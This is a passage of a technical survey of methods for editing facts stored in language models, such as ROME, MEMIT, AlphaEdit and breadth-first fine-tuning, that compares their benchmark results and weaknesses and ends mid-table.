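A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. The input to W is the key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value.

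Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table. The key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that encodes facts about the Space Needle, including that it is in Seattle. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600, so W has about ten million weights, and all keys share them. A plain gradient step that changes the value for one key therefore also changes the value for any key that overlaps with it, just as a step on (1, 2) moved the score of (1, 1.5) in the linear classifier.

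Any matrix can be used this way. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

### Causal tracing

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run it normally and save every internal vector.
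2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" at the input, so that the model probably gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the saved vector.

The effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. A large effect means the vector carries enough information about the Space Needle to restore much of the answer's probability.

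Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at the same token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and they chose layer 18 for ROME.

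The averages hide exceptions. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player".

### ROME's three steps

ROME first computes the subject's key. It puts 20 short random openings in front of the subject's name, records the key at the name's last token each time, and takes the average. Without the random openings, ROME's combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

These models process text from left to right, so the key can't depend on anything after the subject. "The UK's prime minister is" and "The UK's capital is" produce the same key at "UK". A ROME edit to the first sentence therefore changes the layer's output just as much for the second.

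The second step finds the new value v. The weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the 1,600 numbers of v to reduce

average of −log p(a | opening + prompt) + c × KL on "{subject} is a".

The first term makes the new answer likely after the prompt, again with random openings. The second penalises changes in how the model describes the subject in general. It is the main protection for other facts about the same subject, but it doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

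This search has its own learning rate, step limit and penalties. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives penalties for ROME that differ from those in the original ROME paper. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists the penalties for MEMIT.

| Setting | ROME, original paper | ROME on GPT-J, MEMIT paper | MEMIT on GPT-J |
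|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (Adam) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum steps | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Weight decay | 0.0015 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight c of the KL penalty | 100 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The original ROME search also stops when the loss reaches 0.05, and MEMIT limits the change to three quarters of the length of the original hidden vector. The two KL weights for ROME differ by a factor of 1,600, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which one the code uses. The learning rate of 0.5 applies only to a temporary vector, and would wreck a model if it applied to the weights.

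The third step solves for the weights. Let the columns of K be the keys of everything the layer already stores, and let C = KKᵀ. If Δ is the change to W, the old values change by ΔK. ROME looks for the Δ that makes the total squared change in old values as small as possible while satisfying (W + Δ)k = v exactly. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier L for the constraint, gives ΔC = Lkᵀ. Hence

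W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with L = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Nobody has a list of the keys a pretrained model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C by averaging kkᵀ over tokens from Wikipedia. An average is enough because multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update.

The weight change is called "rank-one" because it is a single outer product. It leaves a recognisable pattern, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

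### A gradient step and a ROME update

If only one token contributes, one example's gradient at this matrix is also an outer product, δkᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, as in MEND. A gradient step adds −ηδkᵀ to W, while ROME adds L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The main difference is that ROME replaces k with C⁻¹k.

For any other key k′, the change in output relative to the change at the target is

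- k·k′ / k·k after a gradient step,
- kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k after a ROME update.

Suppose a layer stores eleven old facts. Ten of them have the key (1, 0) and one has the key (0, 1), so C is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. The target's key is k = (1, 1), which overlaps equally with both old keys. Then C⁻¹k is (0.1, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.1.

| | Gradient step | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the common key (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.09 |
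| Change at the rare key (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Total squared change over the eleven facts | 2.75 | 0.91 |

ROME moves most of the disturbance to the rarely used direction. This cuts the total by two thirds, but the one fact stored there changes nearly twice as much as it would after a gradient step. That is worthwhile if rarely used directions store little of value. However, C measures how often keys occur in Wikipedia, and a fact that is rare there can still matter a great deal to the model's users.

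ROME chooses the weight change that produces v with the least effect on old keys. If C were the identity matrix, this would be the smallest weight change that produces v, which is how the passive-aggressive algorithm updates a linear classifier. Fine-tuning could also account for old keys by multiplying its gradient by C⁻¹ on the right, so this advantage doesn't depend on computing the weight change directly.

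The two methods also push the layer's output in different directions. Ignoring the KL penalty, one plain gradient step from the current output would move v along −δ, as in fine-tuning. But ROME takes up to 20 steps with Adam, so v can end up in quite a different direction. Fine-tuning also sums the outer products from all the tokens in the prompt, including words like "is" and "the" that occur in many other prompts, whereas ROME uses only the last token of the subject.

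### ROME compared with fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning on single CounterFact edits. Both fine-tuning methods trained only the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, using Adam at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and stopping at a loss of 0.03. Plain fine-tuning used layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. Constrained fine-tuning used layer 0 and kept every weight within a fixed distance of its original value, 5 × 10⁻⁴ in GPT-2 XL and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in GPT-J.

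The first two columns of figures give the share of prompts on which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The last column gives the share of neighbouring subjects for which the old, correct answer was still more probable.

| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Rephrasings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| | Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
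| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| | ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| | Fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects, constrained fine-tuning failed on about half the rephrasings, and ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models with 50 different edits. When judging which text was more consistent with the new fact, they were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's as constrained fine-tuning's, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

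The baselines were weaker than they could have been. Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer and constraint but report no search over learning rates. Their learning rate was five times the highest Jin and Ren used in their stream of fixes. Adam's first step moves most weights by about the full learning rate. In GPT-J, that is ten times the distance the constraint allows, so the first step would push most weights to their limits, and later steps could do little except move some of them back.

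ROME also had better training data. It computed both the key and the value using prompts with random openings, while the fine-tuning loss used only the plain prompt. Those openings resemble the unrelated text at the start of CounterFact's rephrasings, such as a sentence about a Mexican writer before a question about an American football player.

In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) gave fine-tuning similar help by computing the loss on the answer alone, adding copies of the prompt with random openings, and mixing in 15 similar facts that should stay the same. With these changes, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL succeeded on 98.6% of edited prompts, 87.3% of rephrasings and 69.0% of neighbours. This closed most of the gap with ROME on neighbours, though ROME stayed ahead on all three measures. On ZsRE, the improved fine-tuning did better than ROME, with 99.9% on rephrasings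 against 88.1%. It took about 1.4 seconds per edit, so ROME's speed is no great advantage.

The neighbour scores may miss a lot of damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that comparing only the old and new answers detects damage only when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. They varied the strength of the penalty that protects old keys and found that the usual locality scores correlated only weakly with it. ZsRE also compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with the dataset's answers, but the original Llama-3-8B agreed with the dataset on only 33% of those questions. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, for which KL divergence is the simplest choice.

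### MEMIT

ROME's constraint fixes one key exactly. MEMIT handles a batch of edits and replaces the constraint with a compromise. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the facts to edit, and let R hold the wanted changes in their values. MEMIT minimises the squared error on the new facts plus the squared change to the old ones, which gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = λ × the average of kkᵀ.

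ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error in that value to limit damage elsewhere. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the only major difference between the two objectives.

A batch of one shows what the compromise does. With s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, the formula reduces to

Δ = r(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + s),

where r is the wanted change. This has the same direction as a ROME update but delivers only s/(1 + s) of the wanted change. In the eleven-fact example, s is 1.1 and the edit delivers 52%. If λ makes C₀ ten times as large, it delivers only 10%. UltraEdit's formula is the same with the identity matrix in place of C₀.

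So raising λ has roughly the same effect as lowering a learning rate. Meng and colleagues found that a higher λ preserved more of the model's old behaviour but made edits less successful, with the best balance around 10,000. They used 15,000 for GPT-J.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J, because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make a model more robust. It searches for the change needed in the hidden vector at layer 8, then works upward from layer 3. Each layer l receives

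(change still missing at the last layer) / (L − l + 1),

where L is the last layer, here 8. Layer 3 gets one sixth of the change. MEMIT then reruns the model, measures what is still missing, and gives layer 4 one fifth of that, until layer 8 gets everything left. If every layer delivered its full portion, each would contribute a sixth. If every layer delivered only half, layer 8 would receive 45% of the original change and still leave 23% missing.

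For the main comparison with fine-tuning, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch. The fine-tuning baseline trained layer 21 for up to 25 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, with weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and stopped at a loss of 0.01.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rephrasings | Neighbours | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |
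| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |

The fluency score falls when a model repeats itself, and the fine-tuned model's score of 294 means its text had broken down. Fine-tuning took 29 minutes, while MEMIT took nearly seven and a half hours. MEMIT spent most of that time finding the 10,000 values one after another, but a better program could find them in parallel.

With fine-tuning, Gangadhar and Stratos matched MEMIT's success rates on the same task, scoring 98.8%, 93.6% and 72.0%, but their model's fluency was only 352. Adding a loss on ordinary Wikipedia text restored fluency to 609 and slightly lowered the other scores. This version needed 35 extra training examples per edit, while MEMIT's C₀ has a similar effect without them.

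Meng and colleagues also tested edits with two sets of true facts. They edited the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, which then ranked the new answer above the old one on every edited prompt and on 94% of rephrasings. With the second set, MEMIT raised the model's accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 53% to 86%.

### How much text C needs

Both methods need an estimate of C before the first edit. Meng and colleagues describe their sample as 100,000 items from Wikipedia. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate the sample at about 44 million keys per layer, presumably because each item is a passage of several hundred tokens. Collecting these keys for GPT-J took 36 hours on one GPU.

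Gupta and colleagues showed that nearly all of this work is unnecessary. The formulas require an invertible matrix, and a matrix built from outer products of keys is invertible if it includes as many linearly independent keys as each key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. The edited fact supplies one of these keys.

The minimum sample was too small. For single edits to GPT-2 XL with an exact constraint like ROME's, success fell from 99.9% to 50.4%. One likely reason is that such a small sample barely covers some directions that ordinary text uses. C⁻¹ is very large in those directions, so the update puts most of the weight change there. With twice the minimum, results for GPT-J were nearly the same as with the full sample. Llama-2 needed about ten times the minimum, which is still only about 0.25% of the full sample and takes minutes rather than days.

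### Errors from spreading an edit over layers

MEMIT computes the desired change at the last edited layer and gives each earlier one a scaled-down copy. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that these copies differ in size but all have the same direction. However, a vector that produces the new answer at layer 8 may not do so at layer 4, because four more layers will transform it.

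Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested each layer's portion separately by inserting it into the model's calculation. The last layer's portion raised the new answer's probability by nearly 1, the others by less than 0.7, and the first by less than 0.1. When they instead searched for a suitable change at each layer, the increase was nearly 1 at every layer. This comparison is a little unfair to MEMIT, since a fifth of a change isn't meant to produce the new answer by itself.

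Their next experiment is more persuasive. They edited the layers in order, searching for a new value at each one, and counted the steps until the loss fell below 0.05.

| Model | Average steps at each layer, first to last |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 16.4, 8.4, 1.7, 0.3, 0.1 |
| GPT-J | 10.5, 1.7, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.0, 11.1, 0.6, 0, 0 |

Editing two layers left almost nothing more to do, so Li and colleagues edit only the first and last layers of MEMIT's range, with a separate search for each. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, this raised MEMIT's neighbour score from 51.6% to 83.8% and its success on edited prompts from 65.7% to 99.6%. The gains were smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT already worked well.

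Changes to different layers can also cause harm together that none causes alone. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) found that a model's confidence became a worse guide to its errors after many MEMIT edits. On a measure where 1 means no effect, the changes to all five layers together gave 0.62, while the change to any single layer gave between 0.97 and 1.03.

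### AlphaEdit's projection

ROME and MEMIT penalize changes to the values of common keys but still allow some. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) prevents nearly all of them. It decomposes K₀K₀ᵀ, where the columns of K₀ are keys sampled from Wikipedia, into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the sampled keys lie along it. It then builds a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector along directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. An update of the form ΔP leaves the values of the sampled keys practically unchanged, because PK₀ is close to zero.

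The term that protects old facts is no longer necessary, and the update becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits.

In the eleven-fact example, both eigenvalues (10 and 1) are far above 0.01, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could change nothing. If the second eigenvalue were 0.001 instead, P would keep only the second direction, and an edit with k = (1, 1) would not change the output for the common key (1, 0). ROME would change that output by 0.0001 of the target's change. The projection therefore adds little for a single edit like this, but tiny disturbances can build up over many edits.

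The guarantee covers only the sampled keys at the edited layer, which may not include a neighbour's key. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's neighbour score was 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced this result but found that the method worked unevenly on newer model families. They attribute this to the method's built-in assumptions about the network's structure. In their longest runs, the protection eventually wore out.

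### Does causal tracing find the right layer?

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact separately, then used ROME to change it at each of nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

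At layer 6, reported as ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Edits worked even for many facts that appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

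Part of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they used scores for rephrasings and neighbours, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL, ZsRE or a different tracing method. The result also held for MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning.

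They then tried four variants of the task to make it more like tracing. The edit either restored the model's answer to the noisy prompt, erased the true answer, strengthened the true answer, or made the model give the true answer even when the subject was noisy. The last variant matches causal tracing most closely, and there the tracing effect explained a further 3% of the variation for fine-tuning. It did not explain much more than that in any variant.

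The evidence for tracing comes mainly from averages across many facts. The original ROME experiments found that edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best at around layer 18, near where the average tracing effect was largest. In the MEMIT experiments, editing a group of late layers with small tracing effects worked considerably worse than editing the usual layers. These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because middle layers may be the best place to edit most facts even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help to find the best layer for editing it.

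Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, a strong enough change at one layer can override information from several others. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured in the ROME paper that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, there is no reason to expect that the best layer to edit is the one that stores the old answer.

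Tracing was still useful for choosing which token and type of layer to edit. It pointed to the subject's last token and to feed-forward layers, and later tests confirmed that edits there work better than edits to other tokens or to attention layers.

Gangadhar and Stratos fine-tuned only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, which are among the layers MEMIT edits, and their combined score on 10,000 edits rose from 86.5 to 91.1. This suggests that choosing layers helps, but they report no other groups of layers for comparison, and they also switched from LoRA to training the weights directly. That switch had raised the score by 1.5 points on GPT-2 XL without any choice of layers.

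Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, runs ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. A maintainer who wants to fine-tune could instead try several layers on a few dozen practice corrections. Meng and colleagues did this for their fine-tuning baseline and chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, both far from the layers they used for ROME.

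## Thousands of corrections in a row

Studies that make thousands of corrections have mostly used fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Its poor reputation goes back to *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), which trained BERT-base until it correctly answered 50.5% of questions about a large set of facts. The paper then replaced the answers to 32 facts and fine-tuned only the last layer on them. The model gave 82.5% of the new answers, but its accuracy on all the other facts fell to 1.1%.

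Their remedy was constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move. It minimises the average loss on the changed facts, subject to

|θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ| ≤ δ for every weight i,

where θ₀ᵢ is the weight's original value. After each gradient step, the program moves any weight that has gone too far back to the limit. If δ is tiny, the model can't learn the new answers, and if δ is large, the limit does nothing. At the best setting, the model gave 77.8% of the new answers and kept an accuracy of 43.4% on the other facts. With 512 changed facts, the best of three layers gave only 72.9% and 21.1%.

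Later papers mostly compared their methods with two variants of fine-tuning, FT-L and FT-M. FT-L trains part of one layer, originally with Zhu and colleagues' limit, and computes the loss at a single token position. FT-M computes the loss on every token of the answer but not on the prompt. A loss at one position can't properly teach the model to write both names in order in an answer like "Andy Burnham".

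### Adding rephrasings and other facts

Gangadhar and Stratos improved fine-tuning enough to come close to ROME on single edits and match MEMIT on 10,000. They also tested what each change contributed. The table shows the results for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one training run.

| Training data | Edited prompts | Rephrasings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole sentence | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% |
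| Loss on the answer only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| The same, with 15 rephrasings per edit | 100% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| The same, with 20 other facts per edit as well | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |

Computing the loss on the answer alone mainly improved reliability, the rephrasings improved generality, and the other facts improved locality. Without those facts, the new answer was more probable than the old, correct one for 62% of neighbouring subjects. The full method used 360,000 training examples and took more than two hours on eight GPUs.

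The extra facts were random in these large runs but similar to the target in single edits, probably because a few examples protect little unless they are close to the target. When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only layers 3 to 5, including all the added data raised the neighbour score from 47.4% to 80.2%.

The fine-tuned model did much worse in free text. It scored 5.2 on a measure of how closely its writing matched reference texts about the new fact, compared with 40.1 for MEMIT and 29.4 for the unedited model. Training on Wikipedia text as well raised the score to 29.2, so the model wrote normally again but still showed little sign of using the new facts.

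### One pass or many

*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning looked weak because researchers trained on the corrections in the wrong order. The usual code trained on one correction until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next without returning to it, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It makes many passes over the whole set and takes only one step on each example, or each batch, per pass. Zhu and colleagues' formula averages the loss over all the changed facts, so the depth-first order seems to have come from later implementations.

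A linear model with two weights shows why the order matters. The weights start at (0, 0), input A = (1, 0) should score 1, and input B = (1, 1) should score −1. Fitting A exactly moves the weights to (1, 0). Fitting B exactly then moves them to (0, −1), which lowers A's score back to 0 and undoes the first correction. Depth-first training stops there. If training instead continues with more passes through A and then B, A's score after each further pass is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, while B's stays at −1. The weights approach (1, −2), which fits both. More passes can't help if no weights fit every correction, as happened in the linear classifier worked by hand.

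Yang and colleagues tested both orders on 1,000 ZsRE corrections, training on one example at a time in each. General capability here is the average score on five standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, question answering, sentiment and translation. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that gives more trainable weights to the matrices where they seem most useful.

| Method and model | Order | Reliability | Generality | General capability |
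|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, Llama-3-8B | Depth-first | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3 |
| | Breadth-first | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3 |
| FT-M, Mistral-7B | Depth-first | 41.1% | 24.6% | 18.1 |
| | Breadth-first | 100% | 83.5% | 15.6 |
| AdaLoRA, Llama-3-8B | Depth-first | 3.8% | 3.3% | 44.8 |
| | Breadth-first | 90.5% | 69.7% | 49.9 |
| FT-L, Llama-3-8B | Depth-first | 0% | 0% | 15.0 |
| | Breadth-first | 0% | 0.1% | 23.5 |

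They divided the corrections into five groups and tracked each group's success rate. In depth-first training, every group started with a high success rate that fell as training moved on to later groups. In breadth-first training, all five groups improved together.

Changing the training order helped the models' other abilities much less. Llama-3 scored 57.3 for general capability before editing, and it lost almost a third of that even with breadth-first training. Across all the methods, models and datasets tested, switching to breadth-first training reduced general capability in nine of 24 comparisons.

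Yang and colleagues blame FT-L's failure on its single-position loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because FT-L also failed on CounterFact, where answers rarely have more than one token. *KLOD* counted only 40 multi-token answers among 3,000 for Llama-3.

### Batches and layers

Training on batches instead of single examples reduced the remaining damage. It raised FT-M's general capability above AdaLoRA's, though generality fell slightly. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more stable training, because batching averages the erratic gradients from single examples.

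The number of steps may matter as much. According to *KLOD*, the usual settings for FT-M and for Yang and colleagues' final method both use 25 passes and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but FT-M trains on one example at a time and the final method trains on 100. For 1,000 corrections, FT-M therefore takes 25,000 steps and the final method takes 250. With Adam, the weights can move far less in fewer steps.

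Next, Yang and colleagues trained each layer of three models separately, testing five choices of which weights to train in each layer. Llama-3-8B alone required 160 experiments. The models learned the corrections in nearly every experiment, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work in many layers. Generality was highest in early layers, around 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around 20 to 25. Training only one feed-forward matrix, especially in a later layer, best preserved general capability.

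They prioritized general capability because extra rephrasings can improve generality. They usually recommend training the second feed-forward matrix, which ROME edits, in a late layer. But of the three models, only Llama-3 did best with that choice, in layer 22. They trained all of layer 23 in Mistral and the second feed-forward matrix of layer 6 in Qwen2.5.

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) got a different result for early layers. They taught 25 facts to Llama-3.1-8B, with eight training examples per fact, by adding LoRA weights to the early, middle or late quarter of the network, or to all of it.

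| Layers trained | Correct on unseen wordings | Correct in new contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Early quarter | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Late quarter | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| All | 89.6% | 82.0% |

In all five model families tested, training the late layers worked better in new contexts than training the early ones. Training all the layers worked best on both measures, but the model then applied the facts too widely. On similar-looking prompts where a fact did not apply, training only the late layers scored 23.8 percentage points higher than training all of them.

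The two studies trained different weights and used different tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a maintainer can't assume that one layer is best for every kind of correction. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that training early layers taught a new word for a familiar concept almost as well as training the whole network (97.2% compared with 99.7%), and the word was overused less. For rules of behaviour, training middle layers worked better than training late ones for recognising when a rule did not apply.

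Training a single layer may also be too little for learning a whole subject. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tried training each of six layers on its own at three learning rates, then used the best combination on three specialised collections. One-layer training improved on the untrained model each time but never matched ordinary fine-tuning.

### Comparison with other editors

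Yang and colleagues compared their final method, LocFT-BF (localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline), with specialised editors on 3,000 corrections from each of three datasets. One of the editors, WISE, stores corrections in a separate memory and uses a router that selects which questions go there. The ZsRE results for Llama-3-8B follow.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | General capability | Seconds per edit |
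|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| WISE | 4.2% | 3.5% | not reported | 14.4 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 | 0.58 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9 | 0.22 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the highest generality in six. Its worst generality result was on CounterFact with Qwen2.5, at 11.8% compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. MEMIT trains with random openings like those in CounterFact's rephrasings. A maintainer could easily add them to LocFT-BF, which trains without them.

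The other editors' scores are lower than in many papers because Yang and colleagues made the models write out each answer unaided. The more common test, called teacher forcing, gives the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts the next one. In *KLOD*'s teacher-forced test, UltraEdit scored 63.5% on 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3, compared with 34.9% here.

The comparison still favours LocFT-BF somewhat. LocFT-BF used the best layer from a search on each model, and that search used ZsRE corrections and three of the five tests that later measured general capability. The other editors kept their official settings, apart from batch size. AlphaEdit's reliability on ZsRE was 64.5% in Llama-3 but 2.7% in Qwen2.5, and it might have done better with settings chosen for Qwen2.5.

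After 100,000 ZsRE corrections, LocFT-BF kept near-perfect reliability and stable general capability in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, although generality declined. RLEdit's and UltraEdit's general capability fell sharply after about 20,000. In a separate test with 1,000 corrections, LocFT-BF reached 99.3% reliability on the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. Generality was 68.3%, compared with 83.4% in the 7-billion-weight version. Yang and colleagues used the 20th of the larger model's 80 layers, the same relative depth as in the smaller one, and did not search for the best layer.

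### The missing locality score

Yang and colleagues reported general capability instead of locality, which they consider a less direct and rigorous check for unwanted changes. *KLOD* reran LocFT-BF with 3,000 corrections and compared it with a new training loss designed to protect other predictions, measuring both locality and general capability. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, which scored 62.1 for general capability before any corrections.

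| Dataset | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| | KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |
| ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.9% | 89.2% | 51.2% | 62.1 |
| | KLOD | 99.9% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 61.4 |

On ZsRE, LocFT-BF left general capability unchanged but altered about half of the model's predictions on unrelated questions, so general capability is a poor measure of locality. On CounterFact, LocFT-BF changed almost every prediction for neighbouring subjects, and general capability fell by 20 points. Yang and colleagues had found practically no loss of general capability on the same dataset and model, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

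KLOD keeps the breadth-first order and changes the loss in three ways. It stops raising the probability of the wanted answer at 85%. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions within the prompt, and changes in the relative probabilities of all the other answers. Suppose the model gives "Starmer" 0.60, "Sunak" 0.30 and "Burnham" 0.10. If training raises "Burnham" to 0.85, the remaining 0.15 should still be split two to one, with 0.10 for "Starmer" and 0.05 for "Sunak". The usual loss depends only on the probability of "Burnham", so it allows any split.

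Stopping at 85% alone raised locality on CounterFact only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Most of the improvement came from the penalty for changing the other answers' relative probabilities. Removing it from the full method cut locality from 44.8% to 9.2%. The penalty helped most with answers that had been very unlikely before training, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that surprising words spread furthest. After 150,000 ZsRE corrections, KLOD's locality was about 60%, compared with about 30% for LocFT-BF.

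*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) questions the case for fine-tuning in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. When constrained fine-tuning and a version of MEMIT had about equal side effects, MEMIT's edits carried over to rephrasings substantially better.

### A correction with no batch to join

LocFT-BF succeeded on corrections that someone had already collected. A maintainer with only one urgent correction has no others to alternate with, so depth-first and breadth-first training are the same procedure. Gangadhar and Stratos's approach still applies, because the maintainer can add rephrasings and similar facts to a single correction.

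Yang and colleagues reply that real corrections rarely arrive one at a time, and that breadth-first training can add later ones incrementally. They report no experiment on this. The simplest method would be to keep a list of corrections and, whenever a new one arrives, retrain the original weights on the whole list. At 0.27 seconds per edit, each retraining would take about 14 minutes for 3,000 corrections and seven and a half hours for 100,000. That is practical for many maintainers, though they would have to retest the model each time.

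Training the already corrected model on the new fact alone would be quicker, but it brings back the depth-first problem. When *KLOD* ran FT-M this way on Qwen2.5, reliability on CounterFact was almost 100% after 1,000 edits but only 0.7% after 3,000. General capability had already dropped from 54.8 to 22.7 after 500 edits, so the model was losing its general abilities while reliability was still high.

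O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether more varied training data could prevent a model from forgetting earlier facts. They taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one after another, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. Some models were trained on the same statement of each fact in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the last fact, the models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for those trained on varied examples.

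Whether the model kept a fact depended on how the researchers taught it the later ones. In a second experiment, they taught it one fact and then ten more, choosing repeated or varied training separately for the first fact and for the later ten.

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
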